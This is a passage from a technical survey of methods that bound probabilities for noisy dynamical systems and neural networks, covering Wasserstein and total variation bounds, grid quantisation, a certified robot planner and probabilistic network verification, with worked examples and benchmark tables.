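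**Using the final noise.** The true distribution is not an arbitrary member of the ambiguity ball, because its last step added the same Gaussian noise as the mixture's. Before that noise, some transport plan pairs the true states with the mixture's points so that their root mean square distance is at most the radius θ. Take one pair, a distance r apart. After the noise, it becomes two Gaussians of the same shape, and the formula from the 2024 paper gives their total variation distance as 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1. This is at most r/(σ√(2π)), because the standard normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π). Averaging over all the pairs cannot increase the total variation distance above the average for a pair, and the average of r is at most its root mean square. Therefore

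TV ≤ θ / (σ√(2π)).

For a radius of 0.01, the bound is 0.13, and it holds for unsafe sets of any shape. If the noise is stronger in some directions than others, σ is its smallest standard deviation. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* uses a similar argument, called one-shot coupling, to derive total variation bounds from Wasserstein bounds.

The argument requires a known noise distribution and a radius that bounds the distance before the noise is added. The published Wasserstein bounds provide such a radius when the noise distribution is known. If the true noise could be any distribution within θ_w of a Gaussian, it might be concentrated on a few points and provide no smoothing.

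In the running example, the Wasserstein bound before the noise is 0.108 and σ is 0.1, so the total variation distance at step 1 is at most 0.43. The total variation theorem gives 0.70 with the same four cells. Most of the improvement comes from the two infinite outer cells, which no longer contribute their whole probability. Using the average distance, which is at most 0.083, instead of the root mean square lowers the bound to 0.33. The actual total variation distance is about 0.12. The advantage over the theorem remains with finer cells. With 12 equal cells between −1.5 and 1.5, the bound is about 0.18, compared with the theorem's 0.29. At the second step, the four-cell Wasserstein bound of 0.158 gives 0.63, whereas the total variation theorem's bound already exceeds 1.

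A third argument enlarges the unsafe set and needs no noise. The optimal transport plan pairs true states with mixture states so that the mean squared distance between them is at most θ². If the true state in a randomly drawn pair is unsafe, either the mixture state is within r of the unsafe set or the two states are more than r apart. The probability that they are more than r apart is at most (θ/r)². The probability that the true state is unsafe is therefore at most the mixture's probability of the unsafe set enlarged by r, plus (θ/r)². With r = 0.1, the added term is 0.01.

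The limit on the true probability of being unsafe is looser when more of the mixture lies just outside the unsafe set. For example, suppose the mixture is a single Gaussian with standard deviation 0.032, centred either 0.15 or 0.05 from a wall. The table shows the resulting limits on the true probability of being beyond the wall, using the best value of r in each case.

| Method | Centre 0.15 from the wall | Centre 0.05 from the wall |
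|---|---|---|
| Mixture's own probability | 0.000001 | 0.057 |
| Half-space inequality | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Final noise | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Enlarged unsafe set | 0.026 (r = 0.07) | 0.37 (r = 0.03) |

Enlarging the set works best when the mixture is far from the wall, while using the final noise gives a better limit when the mixture is close to it. A poor choice of r can make the limit too loose to be useful. For example, with r = 0.1, the limit in the last column would be 0.95. All these limits are valid, so a program can compute each and keep the smallest.

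### The worst distribution in the ball

The enlargement argument is simple but does not give the tightest possible bound for a given ball. In *Learn-To-Propagate*, Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues (2026) compute the largest probability that any distribution in the ball assigns to the unsafe set. They use this probability to plan motion for robots whose noise distribution is not known in advance.

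In this method, the centre of the ball is a set of weighted points. With ρ = 2, the amount of probability moved times the squared distance it moves, summed over the points, cannot exceed the squared radius. The worst-case distribution therefore moves probability into the unsafe set from the nearest points first. Suppose the radius is 0.01, so the limit is 0.0001. One point, with probability 0.004, is 0.1 away from the obstacle, and another, with probability 0.3, is 0.2 away. Moving all the probability from the nearer point uses 0.00004 of the limit. The remaining 0.00006 allows 0.0015 to move from the farther one. The worst-case probability of being in the unsafe set is thus 0.0055, while enlarging the obstacle by 0.1 would give a bound of 0.014.

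The same calculation works for a Gaussian mixture, with an integral in place of the sum. In the wall example, it lowers the limit from 0.026 to 0.019 for the distant centre and from 0.37 to 0.29 for the near one. For the near centre, the final-noise limit of 0.18 is still lower because it excludes members of the ball that the system cannot produce.

Figueiredo and colleagues have to learn the ball from samples. They draw a box around some of the samples, divide it into a few cells, and count how many of the remaining samples fall in each. From these counts they compute a radius that is large enough with high confidence. Samples can also fall outside the box, and the method bounds this "escaped mass" separately. If at least p_low and at most p_high of the true probability lies outside, the limit for an unsafe set is

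(1 − p_low) × (worst-case probability in the ball) + p_high.

The formula counts all escaped probability mass as a possible collision. This mass accumulates because each step adds noise that may fall outside its own box. If up to 1% can escape at the start and another 1% at each step, the total can reach 4.9% after four steps and 5.9% after five. From the fifth step on, a robot with a 5% limit on collision probability would fail the check even with no obstacles.

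The planner builds a tree of possible movements. At each step, it moves the points through f, multiplies the sum of the state and noise radii by the Lipschitz constant, and adds the error from merging points. It discards any movement whose worst-case collision probability is above 5%, and it accepts a plan when the worst-case probability of being in the target is at least 95%. The radius soon gets too large for these checks to be useful, so the planner stops at a promising place, simulates the chosen controls from the beginning with fresh noise samples, and learns a new, smaller ball there. The confidence levels are set so that the probability that all the balls are correct is at least 99.99%.

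Figueiredo and colleagues ran 20 trials on each of five systems. They compared their planner with one that simulates 1,000 particles and checks that a padded shape around them avoids every obstacle. The particle planner had two minutes per trial.

| System | State dimensions | Average steps in the plan | Average planning time (s) | Success rate | Success rate of particle planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
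| Switched linear system | 2 | 8.7 | 0.08 | 100% | 0% |
| Vehicle in a maze | 3 | 68.4 | 1.6 | 100% | 85% |
| Unicycle in a maze | 3 | 37.3 | 2.2 | 100% | 80% |
| Tractor with trailer | 4 | 92.5 | 55.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Double integrator | 6 | 49.4 | 1.3 | 100% | 100% |

The planner has to learn new balls along the way, since it failed in every trial without them. The clearest case is the tractor, whose model is a neural network that can stretch distances by a factor of 1.21 in one step. Over 90 steps, this would multiply an initial radius by about 28 million. Learning a new ball roughly every nine steps keeps the factor between balls below 6.

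Low noise makes the benchmarks easier than one might assume from the success rates. In the vehicle maze, which measures 4 by 10 units, the noise in each position coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.00001, so the planner can use very crude approximations. In these experiments, it learned each ball with only two or four points. The planning times exclude the search for a noise-free reference path, which all the methods shared.

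The guarantee again covers each step separately. A 5% limit at each of 92 steps adds up to 460%, so the certificate gives no useful limit on the chance of a collision during the whole trip. In 5,000 simulated runs, Figueiredo and colleagues found no collisions, and every run ended at the target. For a single plan, 5,000 runs without a collision would put the chance of a collision during the whole trip below 0.06% with 95% confidence. That is a much stronger result than the certificate, but it relies on simulating the true noise.

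### Bounding the event directly

If an engineer cares about only one event, approximating the whole distribution may be unnecessary. Some methods bound the probability of the event itself.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, start with a Gaussian input and divide the input space into boxes. They use linear bound propagation to prove that some boxes lead only to safe outputs and others only to unsafe ones. The safe boxes' total probability is a lower limit on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the unsafe boxes' total is an upper limit. The method keeps dividing the most probable undecided box until the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen threshold. To decide where to cut, it samples points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. These samples affect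 only the method's speed, because the limits are proved from the boxes alone.

This can be much more efficient than bounding a distance. In the running example, f(x) is above 0.4 exactly when x is above 0.5. There is already a cut at 0.5, so each of the four cells lies entirely on one side of it. Adding up the probabilities of the cells above 0.5 gives the exact probability, 0.159, for the state before the noise. The same cells gave a total variation bound of 0.70, because that bound has to cover every event.

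BaB-prob, Wang and Tsiotras's method that splits on the sign of a neuron's input, also bounds the probability of a single event. With a limit of two minutes per problem, the better of its two versions decided every case for digit classifiers with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 256 neurons, while a method that splits the input space decided 23%. On a collision-avoidance benchmark with five inputs, the input-splitting method decided 92% of cases and BaB-prob decided 48%. In these experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities of the pieces produced by splitting with Monte Carlo sampling, at a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases, so the reported results are statistical, although the method can give a proof.

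Both methods handle one pass through a network whose input has a known distribution. They can handle a ten-step prediction only if we treat the whole run as one large network whose inputs are the starting state and all the noise vectors. For the pendulum model, that network would have 22 inputs and 20 hidden layers. BaB-prob works well with many inputs but less well with many layers. Its success rate fell to 57% on digit classifiers with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

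The two approaches can also be combined by using a mixture up to the second-to-last step and then bounding the event's probability directly for the last one. The total variation bound from the earlier steps must still be added, but quantisation at the last step adds no error.

### The model, the noise and the real machine

Like the distance bounds, all these certificates cover only the system in the equation. In the tractor example, f is a network trained to imitate a mathematical model of a truck. The planner's guarantee and its supporting simulations both concern this network, so neither would show if a real truck turned more slowly than the network predicts.

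The bounds can include the error of f if that error has a proven limit. Suppose that the real next state, before the noise, is always within 0.001 of f(x), and that the noise has variance 0.001. Each step then adds up to 0.013 to the total variation bound, or 0.13 over ten steps. In the Wasserstein rule, each step adds 0.001 to the radius. If the Lipschitz constant is 0.8, these additions total at most 0.005, which the final-noise formula converts to a probability of 0.06. The 0.001 limit is hard to prove because the theorems require it to hold at every state, and test data show the error only at the tested states.

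Noise estimated from the network's prediction errors includes the model's error. The assumed noise is then about the right size but can have the wrong pattern over time. A model that underestimates friction makes a similar mistake at every step, and a gust of wind can last for several steps. The theorems assume that the noise is independent from step to step, and *Learn-To-Propagate* makes the same assumption about its samples. Errors that persist can push the state much further than independent ones, as with the constant offset in Hewing and colleagues' example.

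How the noise components depend on each other within a single step is also uncertain. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, warn that choosing one precise distribution without good evidence can create false confidence. They bound an event's probability for every input distribution consistent with what the engineer knows. For example, if two disturbances each exceed a safe level 5% of the time, and the machine fails only when both do, the failure probability is 0.25% if the disturbances are independent. Without any information about how they are related, it could be as high as 5%.

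## How many components are needed as the dimension grows

Every step after the first requires computing the probability of each new cell under each old component, so the work grows with the square of the mixture's size. A step with 1,000 components and 1,000 cells requires a million probabilities, and a step with 10,000 of each requires 100 million.

Each probability takes little computation if the cells are boxes aligned with the components' axes. A three-dimensional grid with ten cells per axis has 27 cuts, nine on each axis, and each cut requires one value of the normal distribution function per component. But the program still has to calculate all 1,000 cell probabilities by multiplication and find a slope coefficient for each location.

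### The worst case

For the Wasserstein distance, Figueiredo and colleagues prove how many cells are always enough to keep the error added by quantisation below a chosen limit ε. They put a cube of width W around nearly all of the probability, divide it into equal smaller cubes and treat everything outside as one more cell. In n dimensions, with Lipschitz constant L and ρ = 2, the number of small cubes is

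N = ( √(2n) · L · W / ε )ⁿ.

The exponent is the dimension, so halving the error doubles the number of cells in one dimension but multiplies it by 1,024 in ten.

For example, suppose the state is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, L is 1, the cube is 10 wide and the error must be at most 0.1.

| Dimensions | Equal cubes (theorem) | Best grid | Lower limit for any placement |
|---|---|---|---|
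| 1 | 142 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 40,000 | about 500 | 200 |
| 4 | 6.4 billion | about 1 million | 160,000 |
| 10 | 3 × 10²⁶ | about 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ |

The third column uses the placement method described below. The last column is a lower limit from information theory, based on the fact that N points cannot bring the squared quantisation error of this Gaussian below n · N^(−2/n). Good placement reduces the number of points by a factor of several thousand in four dimensions, but the number still grows exponentially with dimension under any placement. The lower limit applies only to methods that replace the distribution with points. Gaussian splitting keeps some of the spread, so it can use fewer components.

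This example is a hard case because the state varies equally in all directions. If the state varies mainly in one or two directions, a grid can put most of its locations along those directions.

### Building a grid from one-dimensional solutions

Adams and colleagues describe the placement method in their 2024 paper on networks with random weights. Finding the best N points for a Gaussian is computationally intractable in several dimensions but easy in one, so they build a grid from one-dimensional solutions. The program first finds the principal axes of the covariance matrix and the variance λⱼ along each one. It then rotates and rescales the space so that the coordinates become independent standard Gaussians. It looks up the best locations for each coordinate in a precomputed table, combines them into a grid and maps the grid back to the original space.

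For four locations, the best positions are ±0.453 and ±1.510. Scaled to the running example's starting distribution, they are ±0.226 and ±0.755. The example used ±0.230 and ±0.763, so its cells were almost optimal.

Let D(N) be the squared error of the best N locations for a standard Gaussian. D(1) is 1, D(2) is 0.363, and for large N, D(N) is about 2.7/N². A grid with Nⱼ locations on axis j then has the quantisation error

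q² = λ₁ D(N₁) + λ₂ D(N₂) + …

Suppose the variances are 1 and 0.01 and we can use at most 100 locations. A 10 by 10 grid gives q = 0.152, putting all 100 on the long axis gives 0.101, and a 33 by 3 grid gives 0.065. For fine grids, the best number of locations along each axis is proportional to the standard deviation along that axis, here ten to one. Adams and colleagues describe it as proportional to the variance in their paper on the discretize_distributions package. This mistake does not affect the software, which computes the error of every layout in its table and keeps the layout with the smallest.

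The 2024 paper also proves that, for N equally spaced locations in one dimension with a suitable spacing, q² is at most 4 ln(N)/N² plus a smaller term. This bound holds for every N, whereas earlier results mostly described what happens as N goes to infinity. With 100 locations it guarantees an error of at most 0.047, while the best 100 locations have an error of 0.016. For two-dimensional mixtures, Adams and colleagues also tried locations found by clustering 100,000 samples, which need not form a grid. These improved only modestly on the optimised grids.

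### The package and mixtures with several peaks

The discretize_distributions package, from November 2025, implements this method with one function that chooses the grid and another that computes the cell probabilities and the quantisation error. Users can also place points symmetrically along each axis, as sigma-point filters do, but only the grids come with an error guarantee.

The 2024 method gives each component its own grid if the components have different axes, which is wasteful when two components nearly coincide. The package instead finds the mixture's peaks, assigns each component to one of them, and divides the locations among the peaks according to their weights. If the components at a peak share their axes, the package fits one Gaussian there and uses a single grid. Otherwise, each component keeps its own grid, and a clustering step then merges redundant points. In an example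 with three components, two of them close together, this approach gives an error of 0.47 with 19 points, compared with 0.46 with 29 points for separate grids.

The table shows the quantisation error for three of the package's seven benchmarks.

| Distribution | Dimensions | 10 locations | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with two peaks | 2 | 0.467 | 0.185 | 0.061 | 0.020 |
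| Mixture from a filtering problem, five peaks | 1 | 0.145 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Output of a Bayesian network layer | 256 | 0.325 | 0.211 | 0.147 | 0.101 |

In the first row, ten times as many locations divide the error by about three, as one would expect in two dimensions. (Adams and colleagues cite a rate of ln(N)/N², but that rate describes the squared error along a single axis.)

The second row levels off, although one-dimensional problems should be the easiest. The convergence proof covers a separate grid for each component and does not extend to using one grid per peak. A Gaussian fitted to a peak can miss the tails of a wide component, and adding locations mostly makes its grid finer without extending it much. This may be why the second row levels off.

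The distribution in the last row varies mostly in very few directions, so that row doesn't show that the growth with dimension can be avoided. Because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000, a grid of 10,000 points can have two or more locations on at most 13 axes. The other 243 axes have one location each and contribute their whole variance to q². Since q is 0.101, those variances add up to at most 0.0102, which is less than a tenth of the total. For a 256-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the best grid of 10,000 points would reduce the error only from 16 to 15.7.

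On a laptop, the 256-dimensional case took under three seconds, and the time hardly changed with the number of locations, so computation time is not an obstacle at this stage.

### Optimised and equally spaced locations

Figueiredo and colleagues measured how much the placement of locations affects the error bound after one step. They compared the optimised grid with a version of it whose locations are equally spaced along each axis. These are the bounds with 1,000 locations.

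| Dimensions | Optimised grid | Equally spaced grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0087 | 0.0169 |
| 2 | 0.0248 | 0.0539 |
| 3 | 0.0410 | 0.1801 |
| 4 | 0.2111 | 0.6161 |

In three and four dimensions, 100 optimised locations give a better bound than 1,000 equally spaced ones. In four dimensions, the bound with 100 optimised locations is 0.408.

The rows do not show how the error depends on dimension, because each uses a different function and starting distribution. The two-dimensional test is also much easier than its bound suggests. Its function triples the first coordinate and caps it at 2. That coordinate starts with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.14, so the output is 2 for practically every state. The function multiplies the second coordinate by 0.001. A single location at the mean would therefore have an actual error of about 0.0007, while the proved bound with 1,000 locations is 0.0248.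 Most of those 1,000 locations only tighten the bound.

The one-dimensional bound could also be smaller. The function has a Lipschitz constant of 3, and the best 1,000 locations for a standard Gaussian have a quantisation error of 0.0016, so the Lipschitz bound alone would give 0.005.

### Merging the propagated points

In their paper on additive noise, Adams and colleagues apply f and then merge the resulting points with k-means. This clustering algorithm assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each group becomes one point with the group's total probability. With 1,000 locations and ten retained points, the next step requires 10,000 cell probabilities instead of a million.

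Merging adds at most m to the new radius, where m is the Wasserstein distance between the points before and after merging. Computing m does not require a linear programme. Once k-means has converged, every point moves to its nearest centre, and no transport plan gives a smaller mean squared distance. So m is the root mean square distance between the points and their centres, weighted by probability.

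In the running example, the four locations move to −0.305, −0.092, 0.184 and 0.610. Merging the two leftmost points at their weighted mean, −0.160, gives m = 0.070 and raises the proved radius at step 1 from 0.108 to 0.178. The actual distance before the noise is added is 0.129, because the quantisation and merging errors partly cancel, and their squares add rather than the errors themselves.

For the neural pendulum, Adams and colleagues varied both numbers and computed the radius after 20 steps.

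| Locations | 1 retained point | 5 retained points | 10 retained points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.492 | 0.447 |
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.423 | 0.391 |
| 1,000 | 0.424 | 0.392 | 0.355 |

The radius falls by only 36% from the coarsest setting to the finest. (The pendulum radius of 0.423 in the earlier comparison of noise uncertainty matches five retained points, although the paper's caption gives ten.)

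The column for one retained point helps explain why the improvement is so slow. With one point, the approximation at each step is a single Gaussian with the variances of the noise, 0.0001 and 0.0005. The best grids for this Gaussian have quantisation errors of 0.0087, 0.0033 and 0.0011 for the three location counts. The pendulum's effective slope is close to 1, so over 20 steps these errors add up to about 0.17, 0.07 and 0.02. That accounts for most of the fall from 0.554 to 0.424. Uncertainty about the start and the noise contributes another 0.02, and the remaining 0.38 or so comes from merging.

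Increasing the number of locations from 100 to 1,000 helps little, which Adams and colleagues take as a sign that 100 are enough. More likely, merging already causes most of the error by then, so retaining more points would reduce the error more than adding locations. Merging Gaussians instead of points, as the 2024 paper does for random networks, could also help by preserving the spread, although each component might then need its own grid. Adams and colleagues suggest better compression as future work.

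### The largest systems tested

The largest system that Adams or Figueiredo and their colleagues propagated over time from a given starting distribution is the four-dimensional linear water-tank model. The planner in *Learn-To-Propagate* handled six dimensions, but with distributions learned from samples. In the two 2025 propagation papers, the neural networks that run over several steps have at most three dimensions.

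Even the four-dimensional water tanks have fewer effective dimensions, because one coordinate has 93% of the starting variance and a grid can place most of its locations along it. Stability also affects the bounds. Figueiredo and colleagues found consistently larger one-step bounds for the three-dimensional Dubins car than for the tanks, because the car's dynamics amplify errors.

For a single step, Figueiredo and colleagues tested up to ten dimensions with one sigmoid layer. Its weight matrix is diagonal, with one entry of 3, one of 0.03 and eight of 0.007 or less. The first input barely varies, so the output barely varies either. The output's root mean square distance from its mean is about 0.012, so a single point at its mean would approximate it to within about 0.012. This test shows that the software can handle ten coordinates, but not that the method works for a distribution that varies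 substantially in ten directions.

### Training a network to represent the density

Kong, Lahijanian and McMahon (2026), in *Physics-informed Learning for Orbital Uncertainty Propagation with Error Bounds*, avoid quantisation. They study continuous-time systems, where the density obeys the Fokker–Planck differential equation. Their neural network takes time as its input and outputs the weights, means and covariances of a Gaussian mixture. They train it to match the known starting density and to satisfy the equation at sampled times and states, which makes the network "physics-informed". The training needs no simulated trajectories.

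The mixtures are small, with five or eleven components in the orbit experiments, because each component can have its own covariance. Kong and colleagues have no rule for choosing the number, but they suggest starting with a few components and adding more if the error bound is too loose. Adding components does not always tighten the bound. Training takes longer than the standard approximations, but the trained network returns the density at any time in 0.16 milliseconds.

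A second network is trained to bound the error. It learns the difference between the true and approximate densities, which obeys a similar differential equation with an extra term that measures how badly the first network violates the original equation. The bound at each time is twice the largest absolute value of the second network's output over a chosen region of states.

The factor of two is valid if the second network's own error never exceeds the largest error it predicts. A theorem in the group's earlier work gives a way to check such a condition, but Kong and colleagues do not apply it because it depends on constants that are hard to estimate in high dimensions. Instead, they compare the bounds with analytical solutions or simulations. The bounds held in the reported comparisons, but without the check they are not proved in the way the cell-based bounds are. The bounds also do not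 cover states outside the chosen region.

The method reached six dimensions for an orbit without random disturbances and four for orbits with them. In the six-dimensional case, the bound stayed below about 5% of the density's peak for 7.2 hours. The coordinates make this problem easier because only one of the six variables changes over time, and its rate of change depends on only one other. Kong and colleagues say that their techniques do not remove the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in difficulty with dimension.

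A small error in the density can also allow a large error in a probability. For a six-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, a density error of 5% of the peak could add up to 53 over a cube eight standard deviations wide, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The total is sure to stay below 0.01 only if the cube is at most 1.9 standard deviations wide.

Kong and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by also requiring that the total probability not exceed 1. They divide the region into cells, bound the density in each and solve a linear programme for the largest and smallest possible probability of the event. Filling a high-dimensional region again takes many cells, although they can reduce the number by using small cells only near the event and where the density is high.
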